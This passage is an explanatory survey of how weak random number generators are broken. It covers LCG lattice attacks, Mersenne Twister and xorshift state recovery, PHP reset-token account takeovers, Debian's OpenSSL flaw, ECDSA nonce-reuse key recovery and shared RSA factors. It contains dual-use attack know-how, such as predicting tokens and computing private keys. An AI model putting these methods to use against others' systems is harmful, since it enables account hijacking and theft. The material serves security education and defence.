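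Three consecutive states, such as 42, 7 and 18, are the coordinates of a point in space. All the points that the generator can produce, together with copies shifted by multiples of *m* along each axis, form a regular grid called a lattice. The visible digits confine the unknown point to a small box, and the attacker must find the grid point inside it. More than one grid point can fit only if the grid has a short vector, meaning a small step from one grid point to another. In the example, the step (6, 1) fits inside the box for two outputs, but with a third output it becomes (6, 1, 17), which is too long. The LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, finds short vectors efficiently. When there are only a few outputs, the attacker can use these vectors to locate the right grid point by little more than rounding. A non-zero *c* changes little, since the attacker can subtract its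 contribution if they know *c* and work with differences between consecutive outputs if they don't.

The attacker needs more outputs when fewer bits of each are visible. For one 64-bit LCG, Bouillaguet and colleagues calculated that rounding always succeeds with the top 26 bits of three outputs or the top 15 bits of six outputs. When only six bits of a 128-bit state are visible in each output, 63 outputs are enough, but the attacker needs a slower method to find the nearest grid point.

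Researchers developed these methods in the 1980s, under different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Knuth (1985), in *Deciphering a linear congruential encryption*, showed how to deduce the multiplier, increment and seed from the leading bits when the modulus is a known power of two. The work grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Frieze, Hastad and colleagues (1988), in *Reconstructing truncated integer variables satisfying linear congruences*, introduced a much faster lattice method, but it requires knowing the multiplier and modulus. It solves most cases almost as soon as the visible bits contain enough information to determine the answer. Boyar noted that the method fails for a small set of multipliers.

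Her own 1989 algorithm has no such exceptions and doesn't require any of the constants, but it is practical only when few bits are hidden. It guesses the missing bits of four outputs, proceeds as if they were correct, and tries another guess if it reaches a contradiction. With *t* hidden bits per output, this takes at most 2 × 2^(4*t*) guesses, which is 8,192 for three hidden bits but about 3.7 × 10^19 for the 16 that Java hides. In 1998 Antoine Joux and Jacques Stern extended the lattice method to unknown multipliers and moduli, which removed most of the remaining benefit of keeping the constants secret.

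### PCG, an LCG with scrambled outputs

A designer can also scramble the output instead of only shortening it. In *PCG*, O'Neill (2014) proposed a family of generators that do this and described their cryptographic properties as better than usual for a general-purpose generator. She claimed only that predicting them should be "challenging", not that they were secure. The strongest member, PCG64, was the default generator in the scientific computing package NumPy when Bouillaguet and colleagues set out to predict it in 2020.

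PCG64 is an LCG with a 128-bit state. For each output, it XORs the two 64-bit halves of the state and rotates the result by 0 to 63 places, depending on the top six bits of the state. An observer doesn't know the rotation, so they can't read off any particular bit. The obvious attack is to guess the top half of the state, which takes 2^64 attempts.

Bouillaguet and colleagues found a way to guess far fewer bits. They guess the lowest 20 bits of the first state and the six-bit rotations of three outputs, 38 bits in all. The low bits of the second and third states follow from those of the first, because of the LCG weakness described above. Undoing a rotation gives the exclusive-or of the state's two halves, so each known bit in one half gives the matching bit in the other. This leaves an ordinary 64-bit LCG with the top 26 bits of three outputs visible. The attacker can solve it by rounding,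 then discard wrong guesses by computing the next output.

In practice, guessing 19 low bits nearly always worked, and a 32-core server searched all 2^37 combinations in 42 seconds. This attack on PCG64 assumes the increment is known, but NumPy chose the increment at random too. Recovering both the state and the increment took 64 outputs, or 512 bytes, and about 20,000 processor hours on average. O'Neill sent the researchers outputs from two generators, one with a known increment and one with a secret increment, and they replied with the correct seeds the next day. The secret-increment case took 35 minutes on 512 nodes of a supercomputer. The researchers saw no reason for scientists to stop using PCG64 in simulations, but warned against using it wherever someone might gain from predicting the numbers.

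### The online poker shuffle

In the late 1990s ASF Software, which supplied most online poker games, published its shuffling code to persuade players that the games were fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues, who played poker and worked at the security firm Reliable Software Technologies, read the code and found that a player could work out everyone's cards. They showed this for Texas Hold'em games on PlanetPoker (*How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker*, 1999).

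The shuffle had two mistakes that made some orders of the deck more likely than others, but the random numbers were the larger problem. They came from Borland's compilers, whose LCG has a modulus of 2^32. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, and this generator could produce at most 2^32 of them. The program also restarted the generator before each shuffle, using the number of milliseconds since midnight as the seed, which cut the possibilities to 86.4 million. The researchers reduced that number to about 200,000 by synchronising their clock with the server's.

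The researchers used cards as the check value. After the first round of betting, a player knows their own two cards and the three that the dealer has turned face up. Five cards can be dealt in about 312 million different sequences, so a wrong shuffle among the 200,000 is very unlikely to match all five. The researchers' PC tested two million seeds a minute, so it needed about six seconds to test them all. The first match also revealed the server's clock to within a few seconds, and after that they could identify each new shuffle in under a second. They did not use the method to win money, and ASF changed its algorithm after they contacted it.

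This was seed enumeration, and the remedy Arkin and colleagues proposed mainly addresses that. They recommended a 64-bit generator seeded from a hardware source, and considered Lehmer-type generators good enough for shuffling. But five known cards carry about 28 bits of information. If a 64-bit LCG kept running from one hand to the next, three such hands would in principle contain enough information to determine its state, and therefore every later deal, however good the seed.

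## Recovering the state of the Mersenne Twister and xorshift generators

An LCG uses multiplication, so attackers need lattice methods when its output omits much of its state. The Mersenne Twister and the xorshift generators instead shift bits and combine them with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. These operations are fast, and they let an attacker write the output bits as simple equations.

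Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura developed the Mersenne Twister in 1996 and 1997. It became the standard generator in Python's random module and PHP's mt_rand function. Its sequence repeats only after 2^19,937 − 1 steps, according to *What is Mersenne Twister (MT)?*, an introduction on its designers' website. On their *Mersenne Twister Home Page*, they warn that it is meant for simulations and is not cryptographically secure "as is". Vigna (2019) argued in *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* that once language developers had adopted it, they were bound to keep it, because its faults rarely show in everyday programs.

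### The twist and the tempering

The usual version of the Mersenne Twister, MT19937, stores 624 words of 32 bits each. *Cryptographic Mersenne Twister and Fubuki Stream/Block Cipher* (Matsumoto, Nishimura and colleagues, 2005) gives the rule for replacing them, called the twist. The generator joins the top bit of one word to the lower 31 bits of the next and shifts the result right by one place. If the bit that drops off is a 1, it XORs the result with a fixed constant. It then XORs in the word 397 places after the first. Repeating this 624 times replaces every word.

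The words take up 19,968 bits, but the twist ignores the lower 31 bits of the first one. The state therefore has 19,937 bits.

The Mersenne Twister "tempers" each word before outputting it, to improve the distribution of the top bits. It XORs the word with a copy of itself shifted right by 11 bits, then repeats this on the result with shifts of 7 bits left, 15 bits left and 18 bits right. For the two left shifts, it uses a fixed mask to set certain bits of the shifted copy to zero before the XOR.

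Tempering looks like scrambling, but anyone can undo it. Take the eight-bit word *x* = 10110010 and a right shift of 3:

- *x* is 10110010
- *x* shifted right by 3 is 00010110
- the XOR of the two is 10100100

Someone who has only the last line can rebuild *x* three bits at a time from the left. The shift put zeros in the first three places, so the first three bits of *x* are unchanged at 101. The next three bits of the result, 001, are the next three bits of *x* XORed with 101, so XORing 001 with 101 recovers 100. The last two bits of the result, 00, XORed with the first two bits of 100, give 10. Together these make 10110010.

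The real tempering steps can be undone the same way. For the right shift by 11, the attacker recovers the leftmost 11 bits, then the next 11, then the last 10. For the left shifts, the attacker works from the right, and the masks cause no difficulty because they are public. *Reverse engineering Mersenne Twister with Linear Algebra* (2026) reverses all four steps at once by writing the tempering as a 32-by-32 matrix of zeros and ones and inverting it.

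An attacker who sees 624 consecutive outputs can therefore recover 624 state words and compute everything that follows. The programming blog all that jazz (2010) pointed out that collecting these outputs from a simple web application may take only 624 requests for a token. The attacker can start anywhere in the sequence, because the same rule connects each word to the words 624, 623 and 227 places before it. The twist is reversible, so the attacker can also compute earlier outputs.

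With 623 outputs, the attacker has 623 × 32 = 19,936 bits, one fewer than the state contains. This leaves two possible states, according to jia.je's *Python Random Number Generator (MT19937) Attacks*.

### Equations over 0 and 1

Programs usually show a letter, a digit or the result of a coin toss rather than a full 32-bit output, and an attacker can't undo the tempering when some of the output's bits are missing. But every step of the twister is linear over the two-element field, so each output bit is the XOR of a fixed set of state bits. Each visible bit therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the state bits, even when the other 31 bits of that output are hidden.

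For example, suppose a toy generator has three unknown bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and an attacker learns that

- *a* ⊕ *b* = 1
- *b* ⊕ *c* = 1
- *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c* = 0

where ⊕ stands for XOR. XORing the first and third equations cancels *a* and *b* and leaves *c* = 1. The second then gives *b* = 0, and the first gives *a* = 1. If the third equation had been *a* ⊕ *c* = 0, it would have been no help, because it follows from the first two.

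To recover the state of the Mersenne Twister, an attacker needs 19,937 equations that don't follow from one another. Argyros and Kiayias (2012) proved in *I Forgot Your Password* that the top bits of 19,937 consecutive outputs always provide them. Their proof relies on one of the generator's statistical strengths, which is that these bits are evenly distributed over its full period. If one of the bits followed from the others, some combinations could never occur.

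Recovering the generator's state takes fewer outputs when each one reveals more bits. If a program uses the top six bits of each Mersenne Twister output to pick a number from 0 to 63, an attacker needs at least 3,323 outputs.

Other ranges reveal less. PHP's mt_rand produced a 31-bit number and scaled it to the range the program requested. With a range of seven values, the middle one corresponds to original numbers from about 920 million to 1,227 million. This interval includes numbers on both sides of 2^30 (about 1,074 million), so the attacker can't determine even the top bit and gets no equation. Because of such gaps, Argyros and Kiayias needed between 27,000 and 33,000 equations for PHP's scaled outputs. Their program added equations as they arrived until it had enough, and typically solved the system within minutes.

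### Password resets in PHP

Argyros and Kiayias applied these methods to password resets, in which a website typically emails the user a secret link or a new password. At the time, PHP had no cryptographically secure generator in its core, and many programs used mt_rand to generate these links and passwords. An attacker could request resets for their own account, study the results and predict what the site would send an administrator.

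The researchers listed 16 popular programs or versions of programs with weaknesses in their resets, and rated 14 fully exploitable. Most had several faults. Recovering the Mersenne Twister's state worked against five of the 16, including MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

PHP normally seeded the twister with only 32 bits, so guessing the seed was often easier than recovering the state, as it later was for the Milk Sad wallets. The security add-on Suhosin was meant to prevent seed guessing by filling the twister's large state from better sources, but state recovery still worked on servers that used Suhosin.

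The attacker also had to collect outputs from a single generator. A web server ran many PHP processes, each with its own generator state, and by default it closed a connection after 100 requests. On Windows servers with little traffic, an attacker who reconnected quickly usually reached the same process. On other servers, the attacker could recognise the process by its session identifiers. These included values from another predictable generator in each process, so the attacker could check whether a new identifier continued the earlier sequence.

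The researchers carried out the attack on Phorum, a discussion board. Its password reset function drew eight random letters, kept four and added a three-digit number. Each new password therefore revealed part of each of five generator outputs and hid four others completely. On average, recovering the state took about 1,100 requests, 11 reconnections and half an hour, most of it spent solving the equations. The researchers could then take over any account, including the administrator's.

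While testing their solver, they found that PHP's Mersenne Twister differed slightly from the standard one because a programming error made it take one bit from the wrong word during the twist. An attacker had to reproduce the error to make correct predictions, but it did not prevent the attack.

Argyros and Kiayias asked PHP's developers to add a secure generator to PHP's core. The developers replied that this would be too much work, and recommended a function that required a separate library, OpenSSL. PHP 7 added built-in secure functions in 2015. Programmers still misuse the Mersenne Twister in other languages. The link passwords in Seahub are an example from 2026.

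### Math.random and xorshift128+

The xorshift generators use the same operations as the twister but have a much smaller state. The plain 32-bit version, xorshift128, keeps four words. At each step it computes a new word, outputs it, and discards the oldest. *Recovering the state of xorshift128* (2026) shows that the four latest outputs are therefore the whole state, so an attacker can read the state from them without solving for it.

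JavaScript's Math.random() returns a fraction between 0 and 1. Researchers had shown that it was predictable in the main browsers, and *Google Chrome v3.0 (Beta) Math.random vulnerability* later found that Google's revised algorithm had not fixed the problem. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome and in the server platform Node.js, used a poor 64-bit generator until late 2015, when it switched to xorshift128+, which has 128 bits of state. Firefox and Safari switched too. V8's *There’s Math.random(), and then there’s Math.random()* reports that the new generator passes all the tests in a demanding statistical suite but is still not cryptographically secure.

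The state of xorshift128+ consists of two 64-bit words. At each step, the second word moves into the first place, and the generator makes the new second word by XORing both old words with shifted copies of themselves, using shifts of 23, 17 and 26 places. The plus sign in the name refers to adding the two words to make the output. V8 dropped the addition in version 7.1 and then turned the top 52 bits of the first word directly into the fraction.

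Because the second word moves into first place, two consecutive outputs reveal the top 52 bits of both words. Only 12 bits of each remain hidden, so an attacker could try all 16.8 million combinations of the 24 hidden bits. A third output narrows these to 4,096 candidates. It brings the total to 156 visible bits for 128 unknown ones, but the 12 hidden bits of the second word affect only the hidden part of that output. Those bits affect the visible part of the fourth output, which identifies the right candidate. V8 has since changed how it converts the word to a fraction, but the same reasoning applies.

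An attacker can still recover the state from rounded outputs, but needs more of them. A program that shows a whole number from 0 to 7 reveals three bits each time, so the attacker needs at least 43 outputs. A puzzle solution listed on CTFtime, an archive of hacking competitions, recovers V8's state from rounded outputs using the same kind of equations as for the Mersenne Twister.

Firefox kept the addition, which is harder to describe with linear equations because adding 1 and 1 carries into the next bit, while XORing them doesn't. But the lowest bit of a sum receives no carry, so it still gives one linear equation per output, and 128 consecutive full outputs would be enough to recover the state. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, can also handle the carries. *Predicting Math.random() in Firefox using Z3 SMT-solver* used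 one on Firefox's outputs and found exactly one matching state.

V8 produces random numbers in batches of 64, stores each batch in a cache and hands the values out from the end. If the batches had four values, a program would receive the fourth, third, second and first, then the eighth, seventh, sixth and fifth. An attacker who ignores this will find that no state fits the observed values. The attacker instead has to reverse the order of those values, then run the generator backwards to predict the rest of the batch. Four consecutive outputs come from the same batch about 95% of the time. If they don't, the attacker can try each possible position of the boundary between batches.

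The engine also keeps a separate state for each context, which in a browser roughly means each page or frame, so calling Math.random() on one website doesn't reveal another's random numbers. But a Node.js server often handles all its users in one context, so values shown to one user can reveal values meant for another.

When a program sends a form with several fields, it separates them with a random piece of text called a boundary. *GHSA-c76h-2ccp-4975* (GitHub Advisory Database, January 2025) reported that undici, a widely used HTTP client for Node.js, chose its boundaries with Math.random(). *GHSA-fjxv-7rqg-78g4* (GitHub Advisory Database, July 2025) reported nearly the same fault in form-data, another widely used JavaScript package, and rated it critical. An attacker who predicted the boundary could include it in a field they controlled and follow it with extra fields, which the receiving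 server would accept as the program's own.

The form-data attack worked only if the program put the attacker's text into such a request and revealed other values from Math.random(). A program can easily meet the second condition by accident. Many servers attach a random identifier to each request so that engineers can trace errors, and the July advisory describes Math.random() as a fine source for these because they aren't secret. But if the identifiers come from the same generator as the boundary, an attacker who sees them can work out the boundary.

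### How many outputs each generator needs

The table compares these generators with those in the previous section. We assume that the attacker sees consecutive outputs, and sees each one in full except in the row on single bits.

| Generator | State | Visible bits per output | Outputs needed | Work for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| java.util.Random (nextInt) | 48 bits | 32 | 2 | 65,536 guesses |
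| lehmer64 | 128 bits | 64 | 3 | 31 arithmetic operations |
| xorshift128 | 128 bits | 32 | 4 | None |
| xorshift128+ in V8 | 128 bits | 52 | 4 | At most 16.8 million guesses |
| MT19937 | 19,937 bits | 32 | 624 | Undoing the tempering |
| MT19937, top bit only | 19,937 bits | 1 | 19,937 | Solving linear equations |
| PCG64, secret increment | 128 bits, plus the increment | 64 | 64 | About 20,000 processor hours |

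A large state protects a generator only by forcing the attacker to collect more outputs. The Mersenne Twister's state is about 156 times as large as PCG64's 128-bit state, but recovering it takes far less computation because PCG64's variable rotations make the equations relating its outputs to its state nonlinear.

### Hashing, discarding and reseeding

Programmers who know that a generator is weak sometimes try to hide its outputs, for example by hashing them. Hashing can stop state recovery because a good hash function is not linear, so an attacker can't write useful equations for its result. But if a program hashes each 32-bit output separately, an attacker can hash all 2^32 possible outputs within seconds and recover every output by comparing the results with the 624 observed hashes.

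Hashing several outputs together prevents that search, and the twister's designers recommended compressing its outputs with MD5 or SHA-1. But hashing does not protect a generator whose seed can be guessed. MediaWiki gave users a token made by hashing two twister outputs with MD5. Argyros and Kiayias tried every 32-bit seed, hashing the outputs in the same way, in about 70 minutes on a laptop. A month after they presented their work, the developer Solar Designer (2012) told a security mailing list that his program could search all the seeds in about a minute when the outputs were not hashed.

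Adding a secret key to the hash may not prevent an attack if the generator has too few possible seeds. The website builder Joomla hashed its reset tokens with a 16-byte secret, but a newly started process had only 2^32 possible seeds. Argyros and Kiayias described an attack that works without knowing the secret, and estimated that it would take about 185,000 requests, or a little over an hour. The attacker collects about 46,000 pairs of consecutive tokens from new processes, then keeps requesting tokens until one matches the first token of a pair. The attacker then requests a reset for the victim's account, which will get the second token of that pair.

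The forum program MyBB XORed each output with a secret number instead of hashing it. It used the same secret for all eight characters of a token, so XORing two of the results cancelled the secret. For example, if the outputs are 1010 and 0111 and the secret is 1100, the results are 0110 and 1011. The XOR of either pair is 1101. These XORs are still linear in the twister's state, so the attacker can solve for the state as before. To predict another user's token, the attacker must also guess the secret used for it, which was feasible only on servers with Suhosin and no access to the operating system's random source.

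Outputs remain linear even when others are discarded. Phorum threw away four outputs for every password, and the researchers left them out of the equations. But an attacker needs to know where the gaps are. When a busy server draws an unknown number of values for other users between two observed outputs, the attacker has to guess that number, which can make the search much larger.

Reseeding can stop state recovery if it happens before the attacker has collected enough outputs. The twister could be reseeded every few hundred numbers, but V8's generator would need reseeding after every three. Each new seed must also be hard to guess. If a server starts a new PHP process for every request, an attacker can never gather 624 outputs from one state, but can search for each process's 32-bit seed instead. Simple Machines Forum, another discussion board, reseeded the twister at random intervals, using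 a stored number and the clock. The twister's own output determined when to reseed and supplied the next stored number, so an attacker who had recovered its seed could predict both.

Matsumoto and colleagues designed CryptMT to make the Mersenne Twister secure by adding a nonlinear step. It keeps a running 32-bit product of the twister's outputs and reveals only the top eight bits. If it revealed all 32, an attacker could undo each multiplication and return to the linear equations. With only eight, the designers couldn't see how anyone would recover the state, but they called the result only "probably" secure and said it needed more study.

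## Systems that start with too little entropy

The generators in this section failed because too little unpredictable data reached them. Most relied on cryptographic hash functions, and nobody could work backwards from their output to their state the way attackers can with weak algorithms. The programs that used them kept running normally, so the faults could last for years.

### Debian's deleted lines

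OpenSSL is a cryptographic library that many servers use to make keys. Its random number generator keeps an entropy pool that starts as all zeros. The function RAND_add hashes data from the operating system's random source into the pool, and RAND_bytes produces the random output. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) describes how the version of OpenSSL in Debian, a Linux distribution, lost nearly all its entropy in September 2006.

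Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, had warned that OpenSSL was reading uninitialised memory. In RAND_bytes, the cause was a line that hashed in the output buffer's old contents. Those contents added little or no entropy, so removing the line did almost no harm. But Debian's change also removed a nearly identical line in RAND_add, which hashed in the seed data. After that, RAND_add mixed in the length of the data it received but not the data itself.

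Only the process ID, which RAND_bytes mixed in, still varied from run to run. On Linux it could take 32,768 values, or 15 bits. The keys also depended on the type of processor (three variants) and on how OpenSSL handled a file of saved randomness in the user's home directory (three cases). That gives 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys of each size, or about 18 bits. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days, then look up the private key for any affected public key.

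Luciano Bello discovered the fault, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008 in Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. By then Debian and distributions based on it, such as Ubuntu, had been making weak keys for 20 months. The Debian Wiki lists the software whose keys needed attention, including SSH (used for remote login), mail servers, virtual private networks and the anonymity network Tor. A weak key remained weak when copied to a computer that didn't run Debian.

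An attacker with a web server's private key could impersonate the server. If the connection used the older RSA method of agreeing on a session key, the attacker could also decrypt recorded traffic. A busy server that had a sound key but ran the faulty software was harder to attack. Each connection changed the generator's state, so the attacker needed a recording of every connection since the server started.

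Installing an update is enough to fix most security flaws, but Debian's users also had to make new keys, and website owners usually had to get new certificates, the signed documents that link a public key to a web address. To see how quickly they did this, Yilek and colleagues contacted more than 50,000 web servers about once a day for almost six months, starting four days after the announcement. They found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start, 30% still were at the end. In earlier studies of serious flaws, half of the vulnerable machines were typically repaired within 10 to 20 days.

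Certificate issuers caused some of the delay. In 34 cases a website's new certificate also had a weak key, and in 24 of these an issuer had signed the same weak key again. Even replacing the key didn't fully protect a site, because most browsers did not check whether the old certificate had been revoked, so an attacker who had computed the old key could keep using it. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that five years after the announcement, 31,111 SSH servers still had Debian's weak keys, or 0.34% of those with RSA keys.

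### Copies of a running generator

OpenSSL's developers had included the process number to deal with forking. When a Unix program forks, the operating system copies its memory into a new process, including the state of any random number generator. If nothing distinguishes the two processes, both will produce the same "random" numbers. Mixing in the process number makes them differ, but the system eventually runs out of process numbers and reuses old ones.

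*The Android SecureRandom incident* (2013), a blog post by a developer of the Ruby programming language, describes a program by another developer, Eric Wong, that started OpenSSL's generator and then forked a child process, which printed four random bytes. The program kept forking until a later child received the same process ID as the first, and that child printed the same four bytes.

The blogger could reproduce this on Linux Mint but at first could not on Fedora. Mint used Debian's version of OpenSSL, which still left out the harmless line from RAND_bytes. Fedora's version included it, so old data in the output buffer happened to change the result. When the blogger filled the buffer with zeros first, the bytes repeated with both versions.

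OpenSSL's developers did not want to handle forks inside the library, and recommended that programs mix something unique into the generator's state after each fork. Ruby's developers mixed in the time and the process ID. An attacker may be able to guess both, but that doesn't matter if the rest of the state is secret, because the added values only have to make the copies of the state differ. The blogger still wanted OpenSSL to handle forks itself, because experienced programmers, including the developers of the Postgres database, had overlooked the problem.

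Virtual machines started from the same snapshot of a running machine have the same problem. Their process IDs are also identical, so OpenSSL's precaution doesn't help. A snapshot of the disk alone copies any keys the machine has already generated.

The hosting company DigitalOcean warned customers about copied keys in July 2013. Bos, Halderman and colleagues (*Elliptic Curve Cryptography in Practice*, 2013) then scanned the internet for SSH servers and found 5,614 that had used the key shown in DigitalOcean's setup guide. In their October scan, only 68% of about 1.25 million elliptic-curve keys were unique. Not every repeat is a fault, since one company may use the same key on several servers. But many repeated keys appeared on machines with almost nothing in common, and the researchers could not explain most of the repeats.

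### Why two signatures with one nonce reveal the key

Repeated random numbers are especially dangerous in ECDSA, the signature algorithm that Bitcoin uses to authorise payments. The signer has a private key *d*. For each message, the signer picks a secret random number *k*, the nonce, and calculates a number *r* from it using an elliptic curve. Nobody can feasibly get from *r* back to *k*. The signer then hashes the message to a number *e* and computes

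*s* ≡ (*e* + *r*·*d*) / *k* (mod *n*),

where *n* is a public prime number. Dividing by *k* modulo *n* means multiplying by the number that undoes multiplication by *k*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*).

Two signatures made with the same key and the same nonce have the same *r*, so anyone can spot the repeat. If their hashes are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the private key follows in three lines, all modulo *n*:

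1. *k*·*s*₁ ≡ *e*₁ + *r*·*d* and *k*·*s*₂ ≡ *e*₂ + *r*·*d*
2. *k* ≡ (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)
3. *d* ≡ (*k*·*s*₁ − *e*₁) / *r*

The second line comes from subtracting one equation in the first line from the other, which cancels *r*·*d*.

For example, let *n* = 101 and *r* = 20. The two messages have hashes 15 and 50, and their signatures have *s*₁ = 25 and *s*₂ = 79. The hashes differ by −35 and the *s* values by −54, so 54*k* ≡ 35 (mod 101). This gives *k* = 10, because 540 leaves 35 after division by 101. Then 20*d* ≡ 10 × 25 − 15 = 235 ≡ 33 (mod 101). The private key *d* is 37, since 20 × 37 = 740 ≡ 33 (mod 101).

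Sony used a constant in place of the nonce when signing PlayStation 3 software, and hackers computed its signing key. An attacker who can guess the nonce can use the third line to compute the key from a single signature. The older algorithm DSA has the same weakness. Debian therefore advised users to discard any DSA key that had signed anything on an affected system, even if it was generated elsewhere.

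Reusing nonces across different keys can also expose the keys. Jacquot and Donnet explain in *Oops. . . I Did It Again. I Reused my Nonce* that if two people each sign with the same two nonces, their four signatures give four equations that an attacker can solve for the four unknowns, the two keys and the two nonces. An attacker who knows only several consecutive bits of the nonce in each of many signatures can also recover a signer's key, using lattice methods like those used against truncated LCGs.

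### Android's SecureRandom

Android's version of SecureRandom, Java's class for security-sensitive random numbers, came from Apache Harmony, an open-source implementation of Java's core libraries. *Randomly Failed!* (Michaelis, Meyer and Schwenk, March 2013) reported that Android's version destroyed most of its seed.

The generator was supposed to store a 20-byte seed, followed by an 8-byte counter and some padding. For each output, it hashed all three with SHA-1 and increased the counter. But when the generator seeded itself, the code did not move its position marker past the end of the seed. It therefore wrote the counter over the first eight bytes of the seed and the start of the padding over the next four. This left only eight of the seed's 20 bytes, which cut the entropy from 160 bits to 64.

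That August, Bitcoin users noticed money disappearing from wallets on Android phones. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer, told the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2013) on 11 August that some signatures had the same *r*, which let thieves solve for the private key. According to a message published by Openwall (2013) the next day, coins tended to move within a few hours of a repeated nonce. Bitcoin.org's alert, *Android Security Vulnerability* (2013), warned that every wallet generated by an Android app was at risk. It named four apps, including Bitcoin Wallet and Mycelium, and told users to install an update, generate a new address and send all their money to it. Apps for exchanges such as Coinbase were safe because the phone did not generate the keys.

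Google explained the fault in *Some SecureRandom Thoughts*, posted on the Android Developers Blog on 14 August 2013. Android had not properly initialised the generator underneath Java's cryptographic functions, so apps that used it to make keys or signatures might not receive strong random numbers. Apps that called the phone's OpenSSL generator directly, without seeding it themselves, had the same problem. Google advised developers to seed the generator from the operating system's random source and to consider replacing existing keys. It corrected the fault in Android 4.4.

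Google did not say how poor initialisation had led to repeated nonces. Two outside developers suspected that forking was the cause. *Android SecureRandom vulnerability guess* (2013) explains that Android starts each app by forking a process called Zygote, which has already loaded the common parts of Java. If OpenSSL's generator was already running in Zygote, every app began with a copy of the same state. Two runs of a wallet app with the same process number could then have used the same nonce.

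NVD's *CVE-2013-7372 Detail*, the official US record, instead links the thefts to the overwritten seed. That fault alone is unlikely to have caused them, because a generator with 64 bits of entropy would have to start about five billion times to have an even chance of repeating a seed. Forking explains the repeats better, but Google never confirmed it.

The thefts were small by later standards. Nextgov's *Bitcoin robbers pocket $5,800 through Android wallet app glitch* (2013) reported that forum users had counted at least 55 stolen bitcoins. Bos and colleagues searched Bitcoin's public record up to mid-August 2013 and found 158 keys that had been used to sign more than once with the same nonce. Between March and October, more than 59 bitcoins, then worth about $12,000, were taken from ten of those keys and sent to one address.

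The figure of 59 bitcoins covers more than Android, because other wallets also repeated nonces. The researchers traced some repeats to a web wallet whose JavaScript generator was seeded incorrectly, and others to a small device called Bitcoincard. Their paper describes the Android bug as the most prominent cause, but slides that Bos and colleagues presented that year attribute only three of the repeats to it.

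Wallets kept repeating nonces after Android's repair. Jacquot and Donnet searched six blockchains up to June 2024 and recovered 3,620 private keys. The exposed addresses' highest-ever balances total €101 million at November 2024 prices, an upper limit on what thieves could have taken.

In April 2025, the two researchers put a few dollars into each of a set of deliberately exposed addresses to find out whether thieves were still watching. On Bitcoin, someone tried to take the money within a second after a nonce was reused with the same key. Addresses that could be broken only by combining several keys lasted about two weeks. On Ethereum, thieves emptied every address in about three hours.

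### Keys made at first boot

Routers, firewalls and other network devices often generate their keys the first time they are switched on. They have no keyboard or mouse, and often no disk, whose timing could supply entropy. Units of the same product also start with the same software, so thousands of them may begin in almost the same state.

In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) measured the effects of too little entropy across the internet. Using 25 rented machines, they found 29 million computers that accepted HTTPS connections, the kind that secure websites use, and 23 million that accepted SSH, in less than a day. They then collected the computers' public keys and found that 0.75% of the certificates shared a key with another because the devices had too little entropy. They suspected that a further 1.70% came from the same faulty products.

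If two devices are in the same state throughout key generation, they generate the same key. An attacker can buy one device, extract its private key and use it against every other device that shares the key. Bos and colleagues later found about 1,800 devices of one brand that shared a key used to set up encryption, so the owner of one could decrypt traffic to the rest. In that case, the manufacturer seems to have installed a default key.

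Devices that share only part of a key are at even greater risk, because the attacker doesn't need to own one of the devices. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Suppose two routers start in the same state and generate the same first prime. A network packet then reaches one of them and changes its state, so they generate different second primes. Their public keys are different but share a prime.

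Computers can't factor a well-made RSA key, but they can almost instantly find a factor that two keys share. For example, if the keys are 11,413 and 12,827, subtracting gives 1,414, and dividing 11,413 by 1,414 leaves a remainder of 101. Since 101 divides 1,414 exactly, it is the common factor, so the keys are 101 × 113 and 101 × 127.

Comparing every pair in a collection of 75 million keys would take about 90 years at a million comparisons a second, because there are about 2.8 × 10^15 pairs. Researchers instead use batch GCD, which multiplies all the keys together and then finds the factors that each key shares with the rest. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025) applied this method to the keys people use to log in to servers, and also checked those keys for Debian's 2006 flaw.

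*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger) reports that in 2012 two research groups independently computed the private keys of about 0.5% of HTTPS servers this way. Heninger and colleagues also obtained the private keys of about 1% of SSH servers from repeated DSA nonces. *Biased Nonce Sense*, a later paper on lattice attacks, notes that most of these failures came from devices with few resources.

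Linux made the problem worse. At the time it offered programs two sources of random numbers, which Heninger and colleagues compared in a talk. Reading /dev/random made a program wait when the kernel estimated that it had too little entropy, while /dev/urandom always returned numbers immediately. Linux's manual recommended /dev/urandom for everything except long-lived keys. But a device waiting for /dev/random might seem frozen, so many programs used /dev/urandom for those keys too. Just after start-up, /dev/urandom could return numbers generated from almost no unpredictable input.

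The researchers notified dozens of manufacturers, but the problem persisted. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* examined 75 million RSA certificates collected from the internet and found that one key in 172 shared a factor with another. Among 100 million certificates from public logs, which mostly cover ordinary websites, only five had keys that shared a factor. Internet-connected devices accounted for nearly all the difference.

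Elliptic-curve keys have no prime factors to share, so this kind of fault is visible only when two keys are identical. Switching from RSA to elliptic curves therefore prevents the shared-factor attack, but the keys remain just as easy to guess.

### Hardware that supplies bad bits

Hardware generators can also fail. In 2013 another group of researchers factored RSA keys from Taiwan's national identity cards. Bos and colleagues attribute the weak keys to a malfunctioning hardware generator on the cards. The hardware generator in the Coldcard wallet worked, but the wallet's software never called it.

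In October 2025 an engineer at Meta reported a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors to the Linux kernel mailing list. It affected RDSEED, an instruction that returns bits from the processor's noise source and sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. In his test, which kept the memory busy, more than 10% of the results flagged as successful were zero. A working 32-bit source returns zero about once in 4.3 billion calls.

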